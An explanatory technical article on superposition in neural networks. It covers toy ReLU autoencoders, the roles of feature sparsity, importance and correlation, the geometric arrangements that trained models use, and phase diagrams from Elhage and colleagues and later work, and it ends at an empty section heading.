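# Capacity, sparsity and importance as causes of superposition in neural networks

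## Features, dimensions and superposition

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's ear in a picture, and a layer's dimensions are the independent directions it can use to record such properties. Researchers had previously speculated that networks use superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a report from Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to check this directly. They found that superposition occurred only under some conditions, depending on how rarely each feature was active, how much it mattered to the task, and how many dimensions the layer had.

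Superposition is a topic in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network by breaking it into parts that people can understand. Superposition is one reason why individual neurons, the obvious choice of parts, are often hard to understand.

### Activations and feature directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of m numbers, called its activations, where m is the layer's width. One can treat this list as a vector, an arrow in a space of m dimensions, with one axis for each neuron. For a layer of two neurons, this space is a plane. Large language models have layers with thousands of dimensions, but the geometry is the same.

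The term "feature" is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, properties that humans understand, would exclude, for example, an unfamiliar chemical regularity that a protein-folding program might discover. The third, which they adopted tentatively, is properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. Their experiments avoid the problem by using synthetic data, in which each feature is one coordinate of the input and is known in advance.

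The usual assumption is that a layer records each feature along a direction of its own. If feature i has the value xᵢ and the direction wᵢ, the activation vector is the sum

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ,

where n is the number of features. This is the linear representation hypothesis. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors by which language models encode words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". There is also a practical reason to expect directions. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can pick up a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction. The hypothesis has exceptions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, discuss evidence that some models arrange days and months in circles that take up two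 dimensions, though researchers dispute what the circles mean. Superposition needs only the weaker claim that the particular features under study are linear.

To read feature i back out of the layer, the simplest method is to take the dot product of h with wᵢ. If all directions have length 1, this gives

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ.

The leading term is the desired value, and the rest is interference from other active features. When the directions are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), every dot product in the sum is zero and the reading is exact.

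A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually orthogonal directions. Suppose k nonzero vectors are mutually orthogonal and some combination a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ equals zero. Taking the dot product of both sides with wᵢ gives aᵢ‖wᵢ‖² = 0, so every coefficient is zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and an m-dimensional space contains at most m linearly independent vectors. In a plane, a third direction must have a nonzero dot product with at least one of the other two. If it lies midway between two perpendicular directions, a value of 1 on the third feature produces a reading of about 0.71 on each of the other two, even when both are absent.

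A network with more features (n) than dimensions (m) can drop some features, let their directions overlap, or do both. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) classifies these outcomes by r, the number of features that a layer represents. If r is at most m, the directions can all be orthogonal. If r is between m and n, some directions overlap and the network still drops the remaining features. If r equals n, the layer represents every feature, but the directions overlap even more.

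### A definition in two conditions

Overlap alone is a poor definition of superposition, because directions can overlap so much that information is lost. If two features share the same direction, the layer stores only x₁ + x₂, and it is impossible to tell from a value of 1 which feature was active. Shi and colleagues therefore use a definition with two conditions from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026).

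The geometric condition requires every feature in the set to have a direction that is not orthogonal to the direction of at least one other feature in the set. The recovery condition requires a single decoder, meaning a map from the activation vector back to the feature values, that recovers every feature in the set to a stated tolerance. The measure of recovery is

Rᵢ² = 1 − (mean squared error on feature i) / (variance of feature i).

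A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average value. With a tolerance ε, the decoder must score at least 1 − ε on each feature, so ε = 0.1 allows it to leave up to a tenth of each feature's variance unexplained.

The error in this definition is an average over inputs, so a decoder can fail completely on certain combinations of features and still pass if those combinations are rare enough. Whether an arrangement of directions passes also depends on which decoders one allows. Shi and colleagues show that the same arrangement can pass with a decoder that includes a simple nonlinear step and fail with every linear one.

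A layer can also meet the definition without having more features than dimensions. Three features could overlap needlessly in a layer of a hundred dimensions and still meet both conditions. To show that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, one has to count the recoverable features and divide by m. No orthogonal arrangement can give a result above 1.

### Polysemantic neurons and the neuron axes

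Interpretability researchers came to this subject by studying neurons. A neuron is called monosemantic if it responds to only one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Some neurons in image networks detect curves and apparently little else, but Elhage and colleagues report that neurons matching a single clean feature seem to be rare in large language models.

Superposition produces polysemantic neurons by simple counting. Every feature direction has a nonzero entry for at least one neuron, so if there are more directions than neurons, some neuron carries at least two features. The reverse inference fails, and a small example from Shi and colleagues shows why. Store two features in two neurons, one each, so that h = (x₁, x₂). Both neurons are monosemantic. Now rotate the whole arrangement by 45 degrees. The directions become w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71),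 and the two neurons now hold 0.71(x₁ − x₂) and 0.71(x₁ + x₂). Each neuron responds to both features. Yet w₁ · w₂ = −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the directions are as orthogonal as before, and the dot products of h with w₁ and w₂ return x₁ and x₂ exactly. The layer has two features, two dimensions and no interference. It has polysemantic neurons without superposition. (Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance during training, in layers with room to spare.)

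In some layers, there is no reason to expect features to line up with neurons. If a layer has no activation function, one can rotate all its activations, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get a network with identical behaviour but different neurons. Examples of such layers are word embeddings and the residual stream of a transformer, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

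An activation function makes the arrangement matter, because it acts on each neuron separately. The common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the two-neuron layer above has a ReLU and the feature values are zero or positive, the original arrangement preserves both values. In the rotated arrangement, the ReLU sets the first neuron to zero whenever x₂ exceeds x₁. The inputs (0.2, 0.6) and (0, 0.8) then produce the same activations, (0, 0.57), and no decoder can tell them apart. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis: its neuron axes differ from other directions, and training has some incentive to place features along them. They usually reserve the word "neuron" for layers of this sort. Features may still not align with the axes, and superposition works against alignment because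 m axes can't accommodate more than m features.

Superposition makes it hard to list everything a model represents, which matters for AI safety. Someone who wants to show that a model will never deliberately deceive people would like a complete list, because it would support claims about all features at once, including those nobody thought to look for. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a layer with a privileged basis and no superposition, researchers can list the features by going through the neurons. Once features outnumber neurons, a researcher can inspect every neuron and still lack a list of what the layer represents. Even a complete list would not be enough, since a model that knows about the world presumably has some feature for deception. The useful claim would be that such features take no part in particular computations.

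### The ReLU autoencoder

Much of the theory rests on one very small model, which Elhage and colleagues introduced and later papers reuse. It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to reproduce it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x has n coordinates, one per feature. Each coordinate is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a value uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. A small p means high sparsity. The matrix W has m rows and n columns, with m smaller than n, and its columns are the feature directions w₁, …, wₙ. The same matrix, transposed, does the reading. Training adjusts W and the bias b to minimise the squared error, weighted by importance and summed over inputs:

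L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one of the first experiments, n was 20, m was 5, and feature i had importance 0.7ⁱ, so each feature was 30% less important than the one before.

Every part of the model has a counterpart in a real network. The input stands for the activations of an imagined larger network in which each feature has its own neuron, and h stands for the narrower layer that a researcher observes. A low p reflects how rarely most features occur. Most patches of an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King. Importance stands for how much a feature helps with the task. A detector for floppy ears helps a lot in a network that distinguishes dog breeds, while other features would barely change its score. The final ReLU stands for the activation function that a real network applies when it uses the features. The bias lets the model output the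 average value of any feature it drops, which is p/2 here, or 0.05 when p is 0.1. A negative bias can also cancel small amounts of interference.

Written out for a single feature, the output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ).

The numbers that multiply feature values in this formula are the entries of WᵀW, an n-by-n matrix that one can inspect directly. A diagonal entry near 1 means that the model represents the feature, and one near 0 means that it does not. The off-diagonal entries measure the overlap between feature directions. A model without superposition has ones on the diagonal for the m features it represents and zeros everywhere else. Rotating W leaves WᵀW unchanged, and h has no activation function, so the hidden layer has no privileged basis and the model is suited only to studying directions. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues built variants with a ReLU on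 the hidden layer.

In this set-up, the true features are known. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which uses a version with 100 features in 20 dimensions, notes that superposition can be measured exactly here but not in a real model, where the true features are unknown. In a trained language model, researchers have to estimate the feature directions before they can test whether those directions overlap.

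The model is much simpler than a real network. It only stores and reconstructs features, without computing anything new from them. Its loss rewards accurate reconstruction, whereas a later layer in a real network may make good use of a feature without reconstructing its value. Elhage and colleagues say they chose the uniform distribution of feature values arbitrarily.

The assumption that features occur independently is probably the most consequential. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on real text, with 10,000 common words as the features and each input recording which of them appear in a passage. Some words tend to occur together, and the trained models reflected this. "December" and "Christmas" had directions that partly aligned, so the presence of one helped to reconstruct the other. This interference is useful, whereas interference between independent features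 is only noise to suppress. The effect was strongest when the layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights. Results from the original model are therefore safest to apply to features that occur more or less independently, and its inventors thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

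## Why sparse features can share a dimension

Two features can share one dimension with very little error if they are rarely active together. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent on/off features, each equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, and let the layer have a single dimension. Give the features opposite directions, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so that the layer stores

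h = x₁ − x₂.

The decoder reads x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). If only x₁ is active, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only x₂ is active, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. If neither is active, both readings are 0. The decoder fails only when both are active, because the two values cancel and h is 0, as it is when neither is active. Both readings are then 0 instead of 1, so the squared error is 2. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error from sharing is 2p².

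The alternative is to give x₁ the whole dimension and always read x₂ as 0. That reading is wrong whenever x₂ is active, so the expected error is p. Sharing has a lower expected error when 2p² < p, or p < 1/2.

This comparison slightly understates how well a dedicated dimension performs. A decoder with no information about x₂ does better by outputting its average value, p, which makes the expected squared error equal to the variance of x₂, p(1 − p). Against this baseline, sharing gives a lower error only when p is below 1/3.

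| p | Drop x₂, guess 0 | Drop x₂, guess its average | Share the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

The shared decoder can also be more accurate. When h is 0, both features are on with probability q = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), so the best reading for each is q. A ReLU decoder can produce this reading with a small positive bias, which moves the threshold back up to 1/2. The threshold therefore depends on details of the decoder. In a related model with a quadratic activation function, it depends on kurtosis, a statistic that rises as features become sparser. But the behaviour at small p doesn't depend on such details. The loss from dropping a feature shrinks in proportion to p and the loss from sharing shrinks in proportion to p², so sharing is much better when features are rare enough.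 At p = 0.01, the loss from sharing is about 50 times smaller.

### Why linear models gain nothing

The ReLU is essential here. The best linear reading of x₁ from h has an R² equal to the squared correlation between them. The covariance of x₁ with h is p(1 − p), and the variance of h is twice that, so

R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) · 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2.

Since p cancels, the linear decoder explains half of each feature's variance at any sparsity. The ReLU decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. A linear probe on this layer would therefore score 0.5 for a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly.

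An uneven split doesn't help the linear decoder either. If the two directions are a and −b, the scores are a²/(a² + b²) and b²/(a² + b²), which always add up to 1. The split changes how much of each feature's variance the decoder explains, but the total stays at one feature's worth.

Elhage and colleagues describe the general case as a contest between two forces. By adapting an earlier result on linear networks, they write the loss of a linear autoencoder, up to a constant factor, as

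Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wⱼ · wᵢ)².

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls the two forces feature benefit and interference. The sum on the left falls as the model represents more features, because each term reaches zero when wᵢ has length 1. The sum on the right rises when directions overlap, and because it squares each dot product, negative overlaps add as much loss as positive ones. For two equally important features in one dimension, giving the whole dimension to one feature, (1, 0), has a loss of 1. Representing both as (1, −1) has a loss of 2, all of it from interference. Shortening both directions to 0.71 reduces the loss to 0.5 from each sum, which only matches the loss from representing one feature.

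A tie is the best that overlap can achieve in such a model. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, give a short proof for independent, equally important features whose values are symmetric around zero. Let A = WᵀW, let λ₁, …, λₙ be its eigenvalues, and let σ² be the variance of one feature. Compared with storing nothing, the model reduces its loss by

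σ² tr(2A − A²) = σ² Σᵢ (2λᵢ − λᵢ²).

Each term 2λ − λ² equals 1 − (1 − λ)², so it is at most 1. W has m rows, so at most m eigenvalues are nonzero, and the total reduction is at most mσ². Giving each of m features its own dimension achieves this maximum. Sparsity affects only σ², which multiplies every arrangement's score equally. Features with a nonzero average don't change the conclusion, because the best bias in effect subtracts the averages first.

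### What the ReLU changes

With a ReLU at the output, the effect of an overlap depends on which features are active. Elhage and colleagues therefore split the loss by the number of active features:

L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²L₂ + … + pⁿLₙ.

Here Lₖ is the loss summed over all the ways in which exactly k features can be active. As p approaches zero, L₀ and L₁ dominate. L₀ is the loss on an empty input and simply penalises positive biases. L₁ has the same two parts as the linear loss. For an active feature with the value 1, it is

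Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The interference now passes through a ReLU. Suppose the biases are zero, feature i is active and feature j is not. If their dot product is −0.8, the linear model outputs −0.8 for feature j, a squared error of 0.64, while the ReLU model outputs 0, which is correct. If the dot product is +0.3, both models have a squared error of 0.09. Negative interference therefore adds no error as long as only one feature is active. It does add error when feature j is active too, because the overlap then subtracts from an output that should be positive. In the two-feature example, both features are active with probability p².

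A negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too, up to 0.1 when bⱼ = −0.1. The bias also lowers the outputs of active features, but *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model with on/off features can correct most of this error. Multiplying WᵀW and the bias by the same positive number multiplies every output by that number and leaves the zeros at zero, so the right factor brings the lowered outputs back to about 1. Rescaling doesn't fully work for features with graded values. With ‖wᵢ‖² = 1.1 and bᵢ = −0.1, the model outputs 1 for an input of 1, but 0.45 for 0.5 and zero for 0.05.

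*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies the extreme case in which every input has exactly one active feature, and derives a closed formula for the loss. Most realistic settings are less extreme. With 400 features and p = 0.01, four features are active on average, so the L₁ term doesn't dominate the sum. But a feature suffers interference only from features whose directions overlap with its own. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models often sorted features into small groups, where features overlapped within their group but were orthogonal to those in other groups. A feature that overlaps with only one other therefore suffers interference in only 1% of the inputs where it is active, regardless of how many features are active in other groups.

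Overlap can also reduce the loss with activation functions other than the ReLU. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner analysed decoders that raise each reading to an odd power, such as the cube. Cubing leaves a reading of 1 unchanged and shrinks a reading of 0.1 to 0.001. Let p be the probability that a feature is active and m the number of dimensions. For sufficiently many, sufficiently sparse features, the best overlapping arrangement with a cubic decoder reduces the loss by an amount proportional to pm³, compared with pm for dedicated dimensions. In a layer of 10 dimensions, overlap therefore gives roughly 1,000 features' worth of reduction instead of 10, up to constant factors that the theorem doesn't specify. As p approaches 1, the advantage shrinks to at most a constant factor if the distribution of active values is sufficiently well behaved. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner obtain the large gain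 with an intricate algebraic construction, which they doubt ordinary training would find.

### Sharing in trained models

The formulas show that overlap can lower the loss, but training might still fail to find such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues checked this in their experiment with 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 dimensions. They trained a linear version and several ReLU versions on data of different sparsity. The linear model represented the five most important features at right angles and ignored the other fifteen, regardless of sparsity. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As p fell, it began to represent additional features in antipodal pairs, which point in exactly opposite directions, as in h = x₁ − x₂. The less important features shared dimensions first. At the highest sparsity, all the represented features overlapped with others, and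 the models had positive interference and negative biases. A larger version, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and importance 0.9ⁱ, gave similar results.

Feature importance varied in that experiment, so Elhage and colleagues ran a second one in which all features had equal importance and equal sparsity, with n = 400 and m = 30. They counted the represented features by summing the diagonal entries of WᵀW, which are the squared lengths of the feature directions. Dividing m by this sum gives the number of dimensions per represented feature.

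For dense features the ratio was about 1, though each of 30 features didn't necessarily have a dimension to itself. When all features are dense and equally important, many sets of 30 directions are equally good, and the model may store mixtures of features. As sparsity increased, the ratio fell to near 1/2, stayed there over a wide range of sparsity, and then fell further. A ratio of 1/2 corresponds to about 60 features in 30 dimensions, and in the models near 1/2 the features came in antipodal pairs. The number of available features made no difference as long as it was much larger than m, and doubling m doubled the number of features represented. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* also reports more superposition at higher sparsity.

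The ratio may stay near 1/2 partly because of a geometric limit. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can be arranged so that no two have a positive dot product, and m antipodal pairs reach this maximum. With up to two features per dimension, a model can therefore keep all its interference negative, which causes no error when only one feature is active. Any further feature adds positive interference.

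In these models, the fractions of a dimension that individual features occupied clustered around particular values, each of which matches a simple shape. The arrangements below show what changes as sharing increases.

| Arrangement | Features and dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Dot products with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 in 1 | 1 | none |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | 2/3 | −0.5, −0.5 |
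| Antipodal pair | 2 in 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 2/5 | −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31 |

Triangles and antipodal pairs both give exact readings when only one feature is active. When two on/off features are active, they cancel completely in an antipodal pair, but each still gets a reading of 0.5 in a triangle. If each feature is active with a small probability p, the expected squared error per feature is about p² in a pair and about p²/2 in a triangle. The triangle therefore has less interference but uses more space for each feature.

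Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours to illustrate the limits of a triangle. Red, green and blue are represented as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red made of one-third red alone has the same position as a salmon pink made of full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue, so no decoder can distinguish them. If at most two of the three colours can be present at once, each position stands for exactly one mixture. Sparsity makes up for the missing dimension by ruling out the inputs that would be confused with others.

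In a pentagon, even a single active feature gives its two nearest neighbours a false reading of 0.31 each. With no bias, the error is about 0.19p per feature, or 0.95p for all five. Keeping four features in two antipodal pairs and dropping the fifth also takes two dimensions, but gives a total error of about p. When p is small, the pentagon is therefore slightly better even without a bias. For on/off features, a bias of −0.45 and correspondingly longer directions would remove the remaining error whenever a single feature is active. For graded values, the same bias would erase every feature with a value below about 0.3, and the trained pentagons used only a slight negative bias. These pentagons appeared, for example, in models with five equally important features, two dimensions and p = 0.05.

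Elhage and colleagues suspected that these neat shapes were partly peculiar to the toy model. Training also didn't easily move a model from one shape to another, so in two dimensions they fitted each model several times and kept the best result. The claim that features share dimensions more as they become sparser is better supported than any particular shape, because it follows from comparing p with p² and doesn't depend on the geometry.

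### Features that occur together

The argument so far assumes that features occur independently. To relax that assumption in the two-feature example, let r be the probability that both features are active, which is p² under independence. Sharing a dimension by using opposite directions has an expected loss of 2r, while dropping one feature and reading it as 0 has an expected loss of p. Sharing has the lower loss when r is less than p/2, meaning that when one feature is active, the other is active less than half the time.

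Rarity alone is therefore not enough for two features to share a dimension. If they always occur together, r equals p, and giving them opposite directions produces a loss of 2p, even if the pair occurs only once in a million inputs. Features that never occur together can have opposite directions with no loss, even when each is active half the time.

Elhage and colleagues tested correlated and anticorrelated features in small models. The features in a correlated set were all active or all inactive together, but their values when active were independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature could be active at a time. With two sets of two features in two dimensions, the trained models placed correlated features at right angles and anticorrelated features in opposite directions, as the loss from interference would suggest. In a larger model with two correlated sets of ten features in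 ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, and the overlaps were between features from different sets.

With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the models could no longer keep the features of every pair at right angles, so they put the two members of a pair side by side, making the interference between them positive. When the features were sparse enough, with p below about 0.05, all six kept separate directions and formed a hexagon. As p rose, the pairs collapsed one by one into a single direction each, and all three had collapsed by about 0.25.

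In a collapsed pair, features a and b have the same direction, and the layer stores only their sum. This sum is their first principal component, the combination that varies most. In these data, when p is small, each feature has a variance of about p/3, and their covariance is about p/4. When both are scaled to length 1, the sum has a variance of about 7p/12 and the difference has a variance of about p/12. Storing the sum thus keeps about seven-eighths of the pair's total variance in one dimension.

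This result qualifies the claim that linear models gain nothing from overlap, because the proof of that claim assumed uncorrelated features. For two independent features in one dimension, the linear R² scores add up to 1. Here, a linear decoder can read each feature from the sum with an R² of 7/8, so the scores add up to 1.75. Under a strict tolerance, such as ε = 0.1, the layer has lost both features. Under a looser tolerance, such as ε = 0.2, it holds both in one dimension, and reading them requires neither sparsity nor a ReLU.

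Building on this possibility, Prieto and colleagues call features linearly superposed if their directions overlap and a linear decoder can still recover them. The simplest case has two features that are always equal, stored in one dimension with w₁ = w₂ ≈ 0.71. Each feature's reconstruction gets half its value from that feature and half from the other, so it is exact. More generally, if m directions capture all the variation in the data, the best linear autoencoder has no error. The interference on feature i, measured from its average, is then (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, which added to the feature's own contribution, ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ, gives xᵢ.

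Short directions are also why a penalty on large weights encourages the linear arrangement, where the squared lengths add up to only m. When a model relies on the ReLU to filter interference, each represented feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of represented features.

To see when a ReLU model uses each mechanism, Prieto and colleagues generated 12 on/off features that were correlated in a circle, like the months of the year, and varied the model's width. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model learned the same circular arrangement as a linear model. With six to ten dimensions, it switched to antipodal pairs and used the ReLU to filter the interference. With twelve, it gave every feature its own orthogonal direction.

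Their models of real text combined the two mechanisms, sometimes for a single word. The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² scores above 0.5 on ordinary passages, but near zero when each word was presented alone. Most of the model's output for these words came from related words in the passage. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", this interference improved the reconstruction. When related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU prevented a false positive.

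Differences in layer width explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and the 2022 finding that correlated features end up at right angles. In the text models, the directions of the twelve months also moved towards right angles as the layer became wider, and they overlapped in their circular order only when the layer was narrow. The kind of correlation matters too. In the 2022 data, even the weaker component of a pair carried substantial variance, so merging two features lost information about both. The word data came closer to having a few shared patterns that account for much of the variation. Prieto and colleagues don't yet have a theory of exactly when one mechanism gives way to the other.

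Sparsity was the main reason the model could fit many words into few dimensions. In a text model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted the words whose reconstruction passed a threshold of 0.5. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent of these words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. The 522 words could each have had their own dimension, so the model exceeded one feature per dimension only because it also represented the rarer words, which depend on the ReLU.

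## Which features are kept, which share and which are dropped

Comparing p with p² shows when two equally important features should share a dimension. If one feature matters more, it can be better to drop the other and give the more important one its own dimension. A trained autoencoder can therefore leave a feature out, store it in a shared dimension, or give it a dedicated dimension. In their early experiments, Elhage and colleagues noticed that features seemed to switch sharply from one outcome to another. Many features changed at once in those models, so the researchers built smaller ones to see what made a single feature switch.

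### Two features in one dimension

The smallest model had two features and one dimension. The first feature had an importance of 1, and the importance I of the second, "extra" feature ranged from 0.1 to 10. Both features had the same probability p of being active, which ranged from 1 to 0.01. For each combination of I and p, Elhage and colleagues trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. They then plotted what happened to the extra feature and called the plot a phase diagram, after the charts that show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at a given temperature and pressure.

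They compared the trained models with three candidate solutions: W = (1, 0), which drops the extra feature; W = (0, 1), which drops the first feature; and W = (1, −1), the antipodal pair. The loss of each candidate is easy to calculate. Feature values are uniform between 0 and 1 when active, so a dropped feature has a variance of p/3 − p²/4, and this is its squared error if the bias supplies its average. In an antipodal pair, errors occur only when both features are active, and each reading is then too low by the smaller of the two values. The average square of that smaller value is 1/6. The losses are therefore:

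- drop the extra feature: I(p/3 − p²/4)
- drop the first feature: p/3 − p²/4
- share the dimension: (1 + I)p²/6

At p = 0.3, each candidate is best for some value of I.

| Importance of the extra feature | Drop the extra feature | Drop the first feature | Share | Best for the extra feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.078 | 0.017 | not represented |
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.030 | shared dimension |
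| 10 | 0.775 | 0.078 | 0.165 | dedicated dimension |

Sharing a dimension is harder to justify when the features differ in importance, because a collision damages both. When I is 0.1, keeping the minor feature adds errors to one that matters ten times as much. Sharing can still be worthwhile if the features are sparse enough. With equal importance, it is the best of the three options when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. With a tenfold difference in either direction, p has to be below 0.16. On the diagram, the sharing region is therefore widest at equal importance and narrows on both sides. In the dense region above it, the more important feature gets the whole dimension.

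The best candidate changes abruptly because the loss curves cross with different slopes. With equal importance, sharing and dropping a feature both have a loss of 0.109 at p = 4/7. The lowest loss is continuous there, but as p increases past that point, its slope falls from 0.38 (sharing) to 0.05 (dropping), and the weight of the extra feature jumps from −1 to 0. Physicists call this a first-order phase change.

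Comparing three fixed candidates would show a jump regardless of how the trained models behaved, because the comparison includes no intermediate candidates. The trained models provide the independent evidence. Their diagram had broadly the same regions, though the boundaries were blurry near the point where all three meet.

### McGrath's exact calculation

Tom McGrath, then a research scientist at DeepMind, explained the blur in a comment published alongside the work of Elhage and colleagues. Using a version of the model without biases, he calculated the expected loss for every pair of weights instead of three chosen pairs. He represented the possibility that a feature is zero as a spike in its probability distribution, and eliminated the ReLU by integrating only over the inputs for which its argument is positive. He could then plot the whole loss surface and find its lowest points.

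Many of these minima resembled one of the three candidates, though the exact weights could differ. In some places, the minimum moved smoothly from one kind of solution to another as sparsity changed, which explains the blur. In others, there were two separate minima. Training can settle in the worse one, especially near a phase change, where far fewer starting points may lead to the better one.

McGrath also found a solution that the original comparison had left out. When two independent features were dense and both were important, the best weights were about (0.71, 0.71). He called this the "confused feature" regime, because the layer stores the sum of the features and the model can't separate them. Correlated features were already known to merge, but Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised independent features could too.

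The missing bias explains at least part of this result. When the two features are equally important, both outputs equal the average of x₁ and x₂, so the total squared error is (x₁ − x₂)²/2, which has an expected value of p/3 − p²/4. Without a bias, dropping one feature gives a higher expected loss of p/3, because storing the sum lets the model capture some of the features' positive mean. A model with a bias can drop one feature and output its mean instead, which gives the same expected loss as merging the two, p/3 − p²/4.

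Shi and colleagues caution that the trained diagrams show where training ended up, which may not be the optimum. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a replication by independent researcher Bal (2026), one model had 20 equally important features and 20 dimensions, so each feature could have its own. After 1,500 training steps at p = 0.01, Bal's measure still classified about 82% of the features as sharing. After 8,000 steps, all of them had dedicated dimensions. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions take longer to settle, and an undertrained model can look like one with superposition.

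Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the diagrams and reported that they looked quite different with other activation functions.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues repeated the experiment with three features in two dimensions. Two had an importance of 1, and the third was the extra feature. There were four possible solutions: drop the extra feature, drop one of the others, pair the extra feature with one of the others, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension.

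With two dimensions, the same formulas give a loss of (1 + I)p²/6 for pairing the extra feature with another and 2p²/6 for pairing the other two. If I is greater than 1, the extra feature should therefore have its own dimension at every level of sparsity, and sparsity only affects whether the other two share a dimension or one of them is dropped. If I is less than 1, the extra feature shares a dimension when features are sparse and is dropped when they are dense. In the model with one dimension, even a feature of importance 10 had to share once p was low enough, but a second dimension allows the less important features to share instead.

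The comparison left out the regular triangle. For equally important features with small p, the triangle has a loss of about 0.38p², slightly more than the 0.33p² for a pair and a dedicated dimension. For on/off features, the triangle has the lower loss, so leaving it out matters more.

Importance has a similar effect in larger models. Bal trained one with 32 features, 8 dimensions and p = 0.05, making each feature 10% less important than the one before. The model represented 22 features and dropped the 10 least important, so the cut-off was roughly a tenth of the highest importance.

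### Importance and frequency

In these diagrams, both features were always equally frequent. If frequency varies too, its effect is easy to confuse with that of importance, because the loss from dropping a rare feature is about Iᵢpᵢ/3. Making a feature ten times as important has the same effect on this loss as making it ten times as frequent.

When two features share a dimension, the expected error that one causes in the other depends on its frequency but not on its importance. Suppose both features have an importance of 1 and each is independently active in 1% of inputs, so they are active together in one input in 10,000. If the second feature becomes ten times as important, that rate and the expected error on the first feature stay the same. If the second feature instead becomes ten times as frequent, they are active together in one input in 1,000, and the expected error on the first feature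 is ten times as large.

Low frequency alone doesn't make a feature worth dropping from an antipodal pair. For small p, sharing has a loss of (I₁ + I₂)p₁p₂/6, and dropping feature 2 has a loss of I₂p₂/3. Sharing is better when

p₁ < 2I₂/(I₁ + I₂),

and p₂ has cancelled out. A rarer feature offers less benefit, but it also causes fewer collisions.

This cancellation fails in arrangements where making room for one feature pushes others together. Elhage and colleagues showed this with the pentagon that forms when five equally important features all have p = 0.05. They varied how often one feature was active, and the other four directions moved away from it as it became more frequent and closer as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two antipodal pairs made up of the other four features, and the model no longer represented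 the fifth.

The pentagon's positive interference is worth accepting only to keep the fifth feature. As that feature becomes rarer, keeping it helps less, but the interference among the other four remains. Because training often got stuck in the worse arrangement, Elhage and colleagues could plot the loss of both arrangements on either side of the change and confirm that the curves crossed.

### Non-uniform sparsity

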